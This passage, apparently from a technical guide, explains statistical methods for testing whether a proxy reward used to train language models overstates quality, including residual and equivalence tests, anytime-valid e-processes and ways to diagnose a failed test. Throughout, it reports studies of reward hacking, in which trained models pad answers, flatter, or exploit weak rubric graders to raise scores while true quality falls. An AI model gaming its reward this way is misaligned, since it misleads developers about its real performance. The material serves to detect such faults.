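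Woutersen and Hausman propose a way to increase the power of Hausman's test without replacing it with a broader one. When the model is wrong, the usual variance estimate includes some systematic variation as if it were noise. They remove this variation by adding variables, such as interactions, that would explain nothing if the model were right. This lowers the estimated variance and raises the test statistic. In one of their simulations with 800 observations, the standard test detected the fault 32 percent of the time and the modified test 59 percent. Davidson and MacKinnon had suggested a similar change for some linear models.

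Developers testing a reward can similarly remove differences between subgroups from the variance. Suppose the mean residual is −0.25 for medical answers and +0.15 for the same number of coding answers, so the overall mean is −0.05. The difference between the groups adds 0.04 to the residual variance of 0.0625 within each group. With 200 judgments, the total variance gives a power of about 60 percent. If developers fix the sample at 100 judgments per group, the difference between the groups no longer makes the average vary from sample to sample, so they can use the variance within groups, which raises the power to 81 percent.

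If developers instead draw outputs at random from the whole set, the mix of groups varies by chance, and the smaller variance is too small for a test of the average alone. With gaps of −0.20 and +0.20, a test using that variance would reject about 13 percent of the time, although the average gap is zero. Woutersen and Hausman's null hypothesis is stricter and also rules out these systematic differences, so the extra rejections are correct when testing it. Developers therefore need to decide which hypothesis they are testing before they choose the variance.

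### Why a pass is not proof

How much a pass should reassure developers depends on the power of the test and on what they believed before. Suppose they think a fault of 0.05 is as likely as no fault at all. If the proxy reward passes a test with 80 percent power, the probability of the fault falls from 50 to about 17 percent. If the fault is instead 0.02 and the test has 20 percent power, the probability falls only from 50 to about 46 percent.

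In *A Misuse of Specification Tests*, Sueishi (2022) makes a more radical objection to the common practice of trusting the efficient estimate if a specification test passes. He proves that when a model is slightly wrong, the part of the error that a well-behaved specification test can detect is unrelated to the part that biases an efficient estimate. He calls it "merely coincidental" if a test rejects when the estimate is biased. He credits Newey with noticing in 1985 that such tests can miss harmful departures from the model. He also disputes Hausman's premise that the robust estimate stays correct when the model is wrong, because a change in how the data are generated usually changes what the estimate measures.

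A test of a reward avoids part of this objection. If developers draw the judged outputs at random, the average judgment is an unbiased estimate of the panel's average over all outputs, whether or not f is right. The residual test can therefore detect an error in predicting that average. The objection still applies if the goal is quality as the designers understand it, because collecting more judgments cannot reveal an error that the reward and the panel share.

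Sueishi recommends using methods that allow for possible bias rather than using a test to decide whether to trust the usual methods. For a reward, this favors always adding the mean residual to the predicted average, regardless of the test result, even though the corrected average has a larger standard error. Landesberg and Narayan's procedure, by contrast, lets developers reuse the calibration if it passes the test. With 200 judgments, the test would usually miss a bias of 0.02, which would then go uncorrected.

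### The largest gap still open and equivalence tests

A developer reporting a pass should also say how large a fault the data leave open. Suppose 200 judgments give a mean residual of −0.015 with a standard error of 0.018. The test does not reject, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.05 to +0.02. If only overstatement matters, a one-sided bound uses 1.645 standard errors:

0.015 + 1.645 × 0.018 ≈ 0.044

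The developer can then report, with 95 percent confidence, that the calibrated scores overstate average quality by no more than 0.044. Important subgroups need their own bounds, which will be much wider. With 20 judgments in a group, the margin of 1.645 standard errors is about 0.09.

Rare faults need a different bound. If none of 200 random outputs has a particular severe fault, the fault could still affect up to about 1.5 percent of all outputs. At that rate, a random sample of 200 would miss it about 5 percent of the time. For a sample of n outputs, this limit is approximately 3/n.

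An equivalence test bases a decision on such a bound. Its null hypothesis is that the reward overstates quality by at least some margin, say 0.05, and the developer has to collect enough evidence to reject it. A one-sided 5 percent test rejects it when the largest overstatement the data don't rule out is below the margin. The table compares the two tests, again with a residual standard deviation of 0.25.

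| Judgments | Mean residual | Largest overstatement still open | Residual test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.03 | 0.088 | No fault detected | Accuracy not shown |
| 400 | −0.01 | 0.031 | No fault detected | Accurate within 0.05 |
| 2,000 | −0.015 | 0.024 | Fault detected | Accurate within 0.05 |
| 200 | −0.06 | 0.089 | Fault detected | Accuracy not shown |

In the third row, the fault is real but smaller than the margin, so both results are correct.

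The two tests give developers opposite incentives about how many judgments to collect. If the reward overstates quality by 0.05, a developer who collects only 50 judgments will pass the residual test about 71 percent of the time, and collecting more would make a pass less likely. The equivalence test would wrongly clear the same reward about 5 percent of the time. Under that test, a small sample makes it harder to clear any reward, including a good one.

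If the true gap is zero, showing with 80 percent power that the reward overstates quality by less than 0.05 takes about 155 judgments. Also ruling out an equally large understatement raises this to about 214. If the reward overstates quality by 0.02, only 0.03 of the margin is left, and the one-sided test takes about 430 judgments.

Developers should set the margin before seeing the judgments and base it on the decision they face. If the release threshold is 0.70 and the calibrated scores predict 0.74, an overstatement of just over 0.04 would change the decision, so a margin of 0.05 is too wide. An equivalence test of the overall mean also misses errors that cancel out. To claim accuracy for medical and coding questions separately, a developer has to pass the test in each group, with at least 155 judgments in each.

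## Keeping false alarms under control

A residual test at the 5 percent level gives a sound reward a 5 percent chance of failing only if the standard error covers every source of chance variation, the calibration function f remains valid, and developers run the test only once. Calibration already allows for the selection of lucky scores, but several other sources of false alarms remain, and some can triple the nominal rate.

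### Error in the calibration function

Developers estimate f from a limited number of judgments. If those judgments happen to be generous, f will predict ratings that are too high for every later policy, so the mean residual will tend to be negative even if the reward is sound.

Suppose developers fit f on 200 judgments and test it on 200 new ones. By the earlier variance formula, the true standard error is √2 times the reported one, s/√n, so a threshold of 1.96 reported standard errors is only 1.39 true standard errors. A sound reward will then fail the test 17 percent of the time. Fitting f on 1,240 judgments instead lowers the rate to about 7 percent.

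Landesberg and Narayan measured how this mistake affects estimates of a policy's average quality. They computed 95 percent confidence intervals using several methods and counted how often each method's intervals contained the true average. The ranges below cover samples of 250 to 2,500 answers, of which 5 or 25 percent had reference ratings.

| Method | How it treats f | Intervals containing the true average |
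|---|---|---|
| Naive | As exact | 15–52% |
| Jackknife | Refits f with one part of the calibration data left out at a time, and adds the resulting variance | 70–89% |
| Bootstrap | Refits f on many resampled data sets, and corrects the estimate for bias | 93–99% |

The jackknife falls short because it doesn't remove the bias from applying f to some of the answers used to fit it. A residual test would usually do better than these naive intervals did, because its standard error at least includes the noise of the new judgments.

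The bootstrap works for the residual test too:

1. Draw a sample of the same size from the calibration judgments, allowing repeats, and refit f.
2. Resample the new judgments in the same way and compute their mean residual with the refitted f.
3. Repeat about 2,000 times. The standard deviation of the results is the standard error.

### Raters who judge many outputs

Some raters are stricter than others, so one person's ratings tend to err in the same direction. Suppose 20 raters judge ten outputs each, and any two residuals from the same rater have a correlation of 0.1. With a residual standard deviation of 0.25, this would happen if raters' personal strictness had a standard deviation of about 0.08. Compared with independent ratings, the variance of the mean residual is larger by a factor of:

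1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9

The true standard error is 1.38 times the reported one, and a sound reward fails the test between 15 and 16 percent of the time. The 200 ratings give about as much information as 105 independent ones.

Asking the same people for more ratings helps only a little. Even an unlimited number from these 20 raters would be no more precise than 200 independent ratings. Recruiting 100 people to judge two outputs each would lower the false-alarm rate to about 6 percent.

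If developers have already collected the ratings, they can average each rater's residuals and run a t-test on the 20 averages. The threshold rises from 1.96 to 2.09 standard errors because 20 numbers give only a rough estimate of their spread. When every rater has judged both policies, developers can use the difference between each rater's averages for the two policies, which cancels out how strict the rater is.

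Answers to the same prompt can also have related errors. Landesberg and Narayan account for this by resampling whole prompts in their bootstrap. That suited their experiment, where a single AI model supplied all the reference ratings, but with a human panel it would miss the dependence among ratings from the same person. Developers using a panel should resample raters instead, or account for both kinds of dependence if both are large.

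### Changes in prompts or rating instructions

A calibration function depends on how common good answers were in the data developers used to fit it. An answer with a given score is more likely to be good if it comes from an easy prompt, where most answers are good, than from a hard one.

Landesberg and Narayan measured this effect on 9,999 pairs of chatbot answers, with an AI judge estimating which answer in each pair had won. The first answer won about 51 percent of the test pairs. The researchers kept the judge and test pairs the same but varied how often the first answer won in the calibration pairs. The calibrated estimate was 14 points too low when it won 30 percent of them and 14 points too high when it won 70 percent. With 200 yes-or-no judgments, a residual test would reject about 98 percent of the time for a gap that large.

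An older correction, from Rogan and Gladen (1978), kept the average bias below 0.7 points. It uses the judge's error rates on each kind of answer, which can stay the same when one kind becomes more common. But it was noisier. When the calibration and test pairs matched, its typical error was 0.032, compared with 0.009 for the calibrated estimate. Developers can usually avoid choosing between the two methods by using the same prompts for both policies.

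New rating instructions can shift the residual just as much. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, had the same AI judge score about 1,500 chatbot answers twice, the second time with instructions to reserve the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower mark when undecided between two. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score fell by 0.15 for helpfulness and 0.12 for correctness. On a set of text summaries, the overall score fell by 0.23.

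To detect such shifts, Li keeps a fixed set of old outputs with human labels, called anchors, and has the current judge rescore them from time to time. Changes in the product cannot affect these outputs, so if their scores change, the judge has changed. Developers with a human panel can do the same by mixing old outputs with new ones.

The check needs enough anchors to detect a change in the judge quickly. In one of Li's simulations, the judge became harsher while the product stayed the same. With 50 anchors and one rescoring per 20 new items, the procedure wrongly attributed the change in scores to the product in 48 of 60 runs, because the main alarm went off long before the anchors revealed the change in the judge. With 200 anchors and one rescoring per five new items, it never made this error.

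### Harmless changes in the policy

Training changes a policy even when nothing goes wrong, so an alarm that responds to any large change will also go off for improvements. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a LessWrong post from August 2026, gives an example from Wordle, where players have six guesses to find a hidden word. The proxy gave the most credit for yellow tiles, which mark correct letters in the wrong place, while the true score rewarded solving the game quickly. Seven attempts to produce reward hacking with reinforcement learning failed, so the author created hacked policies by training them to imitate a scripted player that collected yellow tiles.

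The alarm relied on records of 2,000 games played by a trusted policy. It weighted each game by how likely the new policy was to make the same guesses, relative to the trusted policy. If a few games carried nearly all the weight, the records were of little use for judging the new policy. The alarm went off when the effective sample size was below 5 percent of the 2,000 games.

| Policy | True score | Effective sample size | Alarm |
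|---|---|---|---|
| Three hacked policies | Fell | 0% | Yes |
| Best benign policy | Rose from about 0.25 to 0.53 | 3% | Yes |
| A policy that got worse on both scores | Fell from 0.25 to 0.17 | 12% | No |
| A slightly different benign policy | Almost unchanged | 64% | No |

The alarm measured distance from the trusted policy, and a much better player is also far from that policy. The author then compared one hacked policy with a benign policy at a similar distance, using six diagnostics computed from the same records. Four of them showed the hacked policy as more abnormal. But to count as specific to hacking, a diagnostic also had to follow the estimated gap between proxy and true score more closely than it followed distance, by a margin set in advance, and none of the six met this requirement.

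This small study used one random seed, a model with 0.5 billion parameters and a single faulty proxy. It also used off-policy estimates, which predict a new policy's results from another policy's records, instead of human judgments of the new policy's own outputs. Its false alarm is therefore a poor guide to how often a residual test would go wrong. The need for benign controls still applies beyond this study. These are policies that developers have good reason to consider sound, but that differ from the starting policy about as much as the optimized one does. One example is the same model trained against an exact checker. If the test rejects the reward on such policies too, a rejection on the optimized policy is weak evidence of reward hacking.

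A few controls can reveal only a high false-alarm rate. Landesberg and Narayan's three benign policies all passed, but a test with a 30 percent false-alarm rate would pass all three about a third of the time. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 5 percent takes 59 controls with no rejections.

Judging other kinds of detector also requires benign examples. In the benchmark *RH-Detect* (2026), AI models scored transcripts for signs of reward hacking. At the same threshold, a Gemini model flagged 2.2 percent of the benign transcripts and GPT-5 Nano flagged 35.3 percent. If 1 percent of transcripts contained hacking and both models caught every case, about 31 percent of the Gemini model's flags would be correct, compared with about 3 percent of GPT-5 Nano's.

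Some alarms cannot work without outside judgments. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study training in which an automatic checker accepts all correct answers and some wrong ones. Training depends only on the checker's verdicts, so the training record would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. They prove that an alarm based on this record alone must go off equally often in both cases, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. Someone who recognizes a known trick in the record can do better, but only by using outside knowledge of what a correct answer is.

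### Repeated tests during a training run

Developers may want to test the reward at every checkpoint of a training run. With 20 independent tests at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

A Bonferroni correction would lower the level of each test to 0.25 percent and raise the threshold to 3.02 standard errors. Detecting a gap of 0.05 with 80 percent power would then take about 373 judgments per checkpoint instead of 196, or almost 7,500 for the whole run.

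Developers could instead pool all the judgments collected so far at each checkpoint. The tests then share data, and 20 evenly spaced tests have about a 25 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. That chance keeps rising with further tests. As Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, anyone who keeps checking an ordinary test after every observation will eventually reject a true null hypothesis.

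Li tried a common version of this practice, which compares recent scores with a baseline and repeats the test whenever a new score arrives. On data in which nothing had changed, it raised a false alarm in 75 percent of runs with chatbot answers and 67 percent of runs with summaries.

A cheaper safeguard is to confirm every rejection with new judgments. If both tests use the 5 percent level, a sound reward fails both 0.25 percent of the time, so the chance of at least one false alarm across 20 checkpoints is just under 5 percent. But confirmation lowers power, because two tests with 80 percent power each will both detect a fault only 64 percent of the time.

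The Wordle study shows the value of confirmation. One policy initially met the author's criteria for reward hacking because its true score had fallen by 0.051. The author then trained two more policies with the same recipe and compared them on identical hidden words. Their true scores changed by only −0.002 and +0.002, so the author withdrew the finding.

How strictly a developer should limit false alarms depends on what they will do after an alarm. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, distinguish between limiting the chance of even one error and limiting the expected share of errors among the selected cases. A developer who will stop training at the first alarm needs to limit the chance of any false alarm, while one choosing subgroups for closer study may accept that a tenth of them will turn out to be fine.

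### Evidence that developers can check at any time

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that developers can check after every judgment without raising the false-alarm rate above its limit. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (Clerico, Wegel and colleagues, 2026) explains it as a betting game. A player starts with one unit of wealth and bets against the null hypothesis on each new observation. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair or unfavorable, so the player is unlikely to become rich.

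For a reward, let x = f(S) − Y, the amount by which the calibrated score overstates a judgment. If ratings run from 0 to 1, x lies between −1 and 1. The null hypothesis is that x averages zero or less, meaning that the scores do not overstate quality. The test has four steps:

1. Start with wealth W = 1.
2. Before seeing the next judgment, choose a stake λ between 0 and 1.
3. Collect the judgment and multiply W by 1 + λx.
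4. Reject the null hypothesis if W has reached 20. Otherwise, continue or stop, as preferred.

Here are four judgments with a stake of 0.8:

| Predicted rating f(S) | Judgment Y | Overstatement x | Multiplier | Wealth W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.20 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | −0.10 | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | +0.30 | 1.24 | 1.32 |
| 0.65 | 0.60 | +0.05 | 1.04 | 1.38 |

The threshold is 20 because 1/20 is 5 percent. Under the null hypothesis, each multiplier averages at most 1, so W averages at most 1 no matter when developers stop. W also never falls below zero. If more than one run in 20 reached W = 20 and stopped there, those runs alone would push the average above 1, which is impossible. This result is known as Ville's inequality. For a 1 percent limit, the threshold is 100.

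How quickly a real fault triggers the alarm depends on the average growth of the logarithm of W. For an average overstatement g and a residual standard deviation s, the growth per judgment is approximately:

λg − λ²(s² + g²)/2

With g = 0.05, s = 0.25 and λ = 0.8, this is 0.040 − 0.021, or about 0.019. The natural logarithm of 20 is 3.0, so the alarm takes roughly 155 judgments on average to go off. The number varies widely, with about half of all runs reaching the threshold within 120 judgments and 80 percent within about 230. A single one-sided test with a fixed sample needs 155 judgments for 80 percent power, so being able to check at any time requires about 50 percent more judgments for the same power. Larger faults trigger the alarm sooner. An overstatement of 0.10 would take about 53 judgments on average, and developers could stop early without guessing its size in advance.

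A stake that is too high can make the test miss a small fault. If the overstatement is only 0.02, a stake of 0.8 makes W shrink in a typical run. The best stake for a fault that small is about 0.32, and with it the alarm takes around 940 judgments. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, hedge by averaging the wealth from a range of stakes. The average is still a valid e-process and grows almost as fast as the wealth from the best stake in the range. Deadlines also affect the choice of stake. Clerico and colleagues show that when early alarms are worth more than late ones, the best bet depends only on the time and the current wealth.

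An e-process does not correct for error in the calibration function f. It may make the problem worse, because with enough judgments it will detect an error of 0.01 in f and count it against the reward. Developers can subtract a tolerance from x before betting, as Li does with an allowance of 0.05. With a tolerance of 0.02, detecting an overstatement of 0.05 takes about 420 judgments at the best stake. Clustered ratings are also a problem, because a strict rater's earlier ratings make the next one predictable. Betting once on each rater's average avoids this.

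Li's e-process for detecting changes in the judge raised false alarms in about 3 percent of the runs where the judge stayed the same, within its limit of 10 percent. It detected a real change of judge model, which raised most scores slightly, in 97 percent of runs with chatbot answers. A conventional change detector with a similar limit on false alarms detected the change in only 8 percent of those runs.

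Reward hacking may start midway through training, after an e-process has already lost wealth on sound outputs. With a fixed stake of 0.8, each judgment of a sound output lowers the logarithm of W by about 0.02. After 300 such judgments, detecting a new overstatement of 0.05 would take about 470 more. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues reduce this delay by dividing the initial wealth among bets that start at different times. With 20 checkpoints and equal shares, the bet that starts when the fault appears has to grow 400-fold, which takes about 310 judgments. If the fault is present from the start, dividing the wealth slows detection.

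Testing several subgroups requires a higher threshold. To test ten of them with a total false-alarm limit of 5 percent, developers can run an e-process for each and reject when any e-process reaches 200. Detecting an overstatement of 0.05 in one group would then take about 275 judgments from that group.

### Choosing the next case from earlier results

Auditors often look at the results so far and collect more judgments wherever the system seems weak. In an ordinary test, this can inflate the false-alarm rate. With an e-process, auditors can do this without inflating the rate if the null hypothesis covers every group they might choose. For example, the null hypothesis could be that the reward overstates quality by no more than 0.05 in any group containing at least 5 percent of outputs. Each bet is then fair or unfavorable under the null hypothesis, provided the auditor chooses the group and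 the stake before seeing the judgment.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues tested this approach on an AI system that extracts facts such as housing status and substance use from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88 percent of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58 to 100 percent across 28 categories. The null hypothesis was that accuracy was at least 83 percent in every sufficiently large group. Their automated auditor was not given the categories, but it learned from the text of the queries to concentrate on those with low accuracy. In a separate simulation with a fault in chemistry questions, an auditor that was told where the fault was could reject the null hypothesis after 15 to 25 observations. When the researchers simulated a system with no fault, none of their methods reported a fault.

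An alarm from such an audit shows that some group has a fault, but testing the average still requires random selection and reweighting. Zhou, Xie and Liu point out that this is risky with an e-process. An output selected at one-fifth of the ordinary rate has to count five times, so a single surprising result could wipe out a large bet. The largest stake that keeps W from going negative therefore falls from 1 to 0.2.

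This makes it risky to skip cases where the AI judge is confident. In the paper's comparisons, a standard design focused on uncertain cases needed more human labels as the AI judge's accuracy rose from 93.3 to 99.9 percent. The proposed design gives each prompt a minimum chance of being selected for human labeling, in proportion to how far the human label could fall below the AI judge's prediction. *CELEUS* (2026) and *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) also combine automated scores with human labels on selected cases, and produce confidence intervals that remain valid no matter when labeling stops.

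Passing an adaptive audit is reassuring only if the auditor could have found the fault. In Zhou, Vossler and colleagues' simulations, auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan often passed systems that had a real weakness. The statistical guarantee still held, because it limits false alarms and does not ensure that an auditor tests the cases where a weakness would show.

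## Finding the cause of a rejection

The residual test compares people's judgments with predictions that depend on the reward, the calibration function f, the sample of prompts and the panel. A rejection means that at least one of these is at fault, but the mean residual doesn't show which, so developers who rewrite the reward straight away may be changing it when the problem is elsewhere.

Landesberg and Narayan split the mean residual into two parts. Let m₀(S) be the true average judgment of the starting policy's answers that score S, and let m₁(S) be the same average for the optimized policy. Then, averaging over the optimized policy's answers:

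mean of Y − f(S) = mean of [m₁(S) − m₀(S)] + mean of [m₀(S) − f(S)]

The last term is the error in the fitted curve, which shrinks as developers collect more calibration judgments. The other term is a real change in how people judge outputs that receive a given score. Training that exploits the reward causes such a change, but so does a stricter panel or a harder set of prompts. Developers cannot distinguish these causes by collecting more judgments of the same kind.

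### Four checks, in order

In the running example, the scores predicted 70 percent approval and the panel approved 64 percent. Developers can narrow down the cause in four steps:

1. Have experts re-rate some of the answers, with more time than the panel had.
2. Refit the calibration curve on the optimized policy's answers and compare it with f.
3. Compare the two policies on the same prompts.
4. Compare the residuals of answers that differ in a feature such as length or flattery.

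The expert re-rating comes first because the other steps rely on the panel's judgments. Experts should re-rate answers from both policies to measure any change in the panel's error between them. A small sample can miss a real change. If the experts and the panel disagree on 15 percent of answers, re-rating 200 answers per policy gives a standard error for the change of √(2 × 0.15/200), or about 0.039, so the check reliably detects only changes of 11 percentage points or more. Detecting a change of 6 percentage points takes about 650 answers per policy.

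Refitting the curve shows at which scores observed approval differs from predicted approval. The table assumes that a third of the answers fall in each score band, and gives three ways approval could average 64 percent when f predicts 70.

| Score band | Predicted by f | Uniform shortfall | Shortfall at the top | Uninformative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 54% | 60% | 64% |
| Middle | 70% | 64% | 70% | 64% |
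| High | 80% | 74% | 62% | 64% |

A uniform shortfall could mean that the chatbot now uses a trick in nearly every answer, or that the panel is stricter. Developers can tell which by having the same panel rate new answers from the starting policy. If those also fall six points short, training is not the cause. A shortfall at high scores may mean that f was based on few judgments there, which developers can check by collecting more judgments of the starting policy's high-scoring answers. In the last column, the score no longer separates good answers from bad ones. With 400 answers, each band's approval rate has a standard error of about 4 points, which is usually small enough to tell these patterns apart.

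A change in prompts alone can produce the whole gap. Suppose that, at the same score, people approve of 75 percent of answers to easy prompts and 55 percent of answers to hard ones. If three-quarters of the calibration prompts were easy, f predicts 70 percent. If only 45 percent of the new prompts are easy, approval will be 64 percent even if training has changed nothing.

Pooling answers to different prompts can also hide a fault. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical questions and graded the answers against checklists. Across all questions, answers with higher grades seemed to contain no more false claims than others, and perhaps fewer, because hard questions led to both lower grades and more errors. But among answers to the same question at different stages of training, higher grades went with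 more false claims (a correlation of 0.18).

The last step is to find the feature that training has exploited. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that a policy can learn to trigger errors that depend on some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword, but not random ones. If the gap comes from exploitation, residuals should therefore be more negative for answers with the exploited feature. But simply comparing long and short answers can mislead, because long answers may also differ in other ways.

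Rewriting answers avoids this problem. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had an AI model rewrite answers to add one feature (length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness) and then rewrite them again to remove it, so both versions in each pair had been rewritten. For each feature, three people voted on each of 100 pairs. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15 percent for lists.

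The reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, although the two often disagreed about individual pairs. Flattery would therefore cause little average gap between these reward models and people. It would cause a large gap with the AI judges in the same study, which chose the flattering version about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people.

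Different faults also change a model's behavior in different ways. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a model to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. They could compute the correct reasons exactly because the rules covered only 124,416 possible situations. They then trained the model with several faulty graders:

- One grader checked only whether the facts that the model cited were enough to settle the decision. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts when three decided the matter. The grader's score reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67.
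- Another checked only the decision itself. Nearly every answer got full marks, so 137 of 150 training steps taught the model nothing.
- Random errors in reading the citations weakened learning without producing a trick.
- Graders that gave somewhat wrong scores but mostly ranked explanations correctly did no harm.

The model was small, the task was narrow, and the size of the damage varied between replications. Still, the experiment is some reason to look for padding when a grader credits content without penalizing excess.

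### Separating the grader's errors from the rubric's omissions

A reward based on a checklist, or rubric, can fail because the grader misapplies the rubric or because the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues used two comparisons to separate these causes. Each prompt had its own weighted criteria, such as "lists at least three symptoms". During training, an AI model called the verifier marked each criterion as met or not, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

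The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. They did this once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then served as reference judges.

In the first comparison, the reference judges applied the same rubrics to the same answers. Only the grader differed, so any gap came from how the graders applied the rubric. The researchers measured this with an exploitation rate, which they computed every 25 training steps on 300 test prompts. They took the criteria that the verifier credited now but had not credited at the previous checkpoint, and calculated:

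exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the verifier newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and all three judges reject four of them, the rate is 40 percent.

| Verifier and subject | Agreement with reference judges before training | Exploitation rate during training | Change in overall quality, judged without the rubric (scale of 1 to 7) |
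|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% | −2.26 |
| Weak, science | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% | −1.65 |
| Strong, medicine | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | −0.95 |
| Strong, science | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend | −0.31 |

The rate can rise partly because real learning slows down, which leaves fewer correct new credits in the denominator. But the rewards also diverged. With the weak verifier in medicine, the model first learned something useful, and the reference judges' reward rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by the middle of training. The model then began to exploit the verifier, and the reference judges' reward ended at 0.36 while the verifier's own reward kept rising.

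Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistakes, but the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, credited claims that the answer only implied, or accepted a related topic in place of the exact claim.

As an outside check, the researchers ran the medical models on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. Another AI model, GPT-4.1, did the grading. The weak-verifier model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The strong-verifier model's score reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

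The second comparison removed the rubric. The reference judges saw answers from the model before and after training in medicine with the strong verifier. They preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when they didn't. On the 7-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its answers were almost three times as long as the original model's.

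The weighting of the rubrics is a likely explanation. About 90 percent of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9 percent penalized errors or unwanted content, so a model could raise its score by adding material. The researchers did not test this explanation by changing the weights.

The judges' preference for the original model also depended on the definition of quality they were given. They were told to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. The preference was much weaker on HealthBench prompts, where the judges preferred the original model in about 57 percent of the pairs with a clear winner.

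All the reference judges were AI models, so they may share errors with the verifiers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared both with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria per subject. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives passes and failures equal weight. The judges scored 79 to 81, the strong verifier 80, and the weak one 75 to 76, so the judges were no closer to the experts than the strong verifier was. The experts also labeled answers from older GPT-4 models rather than the models in the study, and each setting had only one training run. The contrast between weak and strong verifiers is more convincing than the exact exploitation rates.

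Developers can run both comparisons with two groups of experts. One group applies the rubric with plenty of time, and the other judges the same answers without seeing the rubric. If the first group disagrees with the reward, the grader is at fault. If only the second group disagrees, the rubric probably omits something that people care about.

### Two tools for locating a fault

The Evaluator Stress Test checks whether a score depends more on an answer's format than on its content. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, make five versions of an answer with a different format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headers. They make five more that paraphrase or condense the content but keep the format. The test statistic is:

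G = average score lost by changing format / (average score lost by changing format + average score lost by changing content)

In one of the paper's examples, a good summary loses 0.08 when its format changes and 0.15 when its content changes, so G is 0.35, below the paper's threshold of 0.6. A repetitive summary full of bullet points loses 0.31 when its format changes but gains 0.12 when its content changes. G is then 1.63, although the paper describes it as always lying between 0 and 1. Developers should therefore look at the two changes separately as well as at their ratio.

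The researchers combined this test with two other detectors and compared the results with human labels on 1,200 examples. They report that 74 percent of flagged cases were real and that the system caught 79 percent of real cases. Those figures match their results for summaries with GPT-4 as the judge, but the averages across all four tasks and both judges are lower, at about 72 and 76 percent.

The stress test alone caught 76 percent of tricks that relied on format, but only 11 to 18 percent of confident falsehoods, flattery and invented citations, which still work when the format changes. A detector that tracked the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings caught 67 to 71 percent of this second group, so passing the stress test does not replace held-out human judgments.

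The other tool, *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), infers the reward from the model's behavior. It shows a neural network five answers to a prompt, one from the trained model and four from the starting model. The network learns to pick out the trained model's answer, and its scores approximate the reward that training optimized. A second network then splits each score into contributions from many features. An AI model reads the texts that most activate each suspicious feature and describes the feature.

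To find the features behind a trick, developers need about 100 to 500 answers that they already know to be hacked. For each feature, they compute:

H = (average contribution in hacked answers − average contribution in ordinary answers) / standard deviation in ordinary answers

IR³ flags a feature that raises the reward on hacked answers and has an H above 2. A permutation test then checks whether chance could explain the result. It draws 1,000 random samples of ordinary answers, each the same size as the hacked set, and computes H for each sample. The p-value is the share of samples with an H at least as high as the hacked set's.

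With many features, some will have low p-values by luck. IR³ uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep the expected share of false discoveries below 5 percent. The procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k divided by the number of features. The k features with the smallest p-values count as significant. With 1,000 features, the threshold for the tenth smallest p-value is 0.0005.

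The threshold of 2 is strict. The average of 100 independent answers has a standard error of only a tenth of a standard deviation, so a feature with H = 2 is 20 standard errors above normal. The rule therefore detects large effects but will miss smaller real ones.

Beigi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated faulty reward, on rewards that favored length, and on rewards that made models too cautious. For length, it found 22 features, including repetition and needless caveats. The flagged part of the score ranked a hacked answer above a clean one 86 to 91 percent of the time, compared with 68 to 72 percent for the original reward score. Developers without known examples could start from the answers with the most negative residuals. Some of these residuals will be due only to a harsh rater, so experts should re-rate the answers first.

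### Decisions after a rejection

If the panel turns out to be at fault, developers should replace the judgments and repeat the test. Otherwise, they have four main options.

**Recalibration** is appropriate when the curve was wrong where data were sparse, or when the prompts have changed. Landesberg and Narayan prefer to fit a new curve for the policy rather than add the mean residual to the prediction, because adding a constant corrects only the average. Neither correction changes what the chatbot learns if training continues on the same score.

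Developers can withhold absolute scores and report only rankings, as Landesberg and Narayan did for their deliberately unhelpful policy. But rankings can also be wrong if the scores overstate some policies more than others, so developers should estimate each policy's bias before relying on the rankings.

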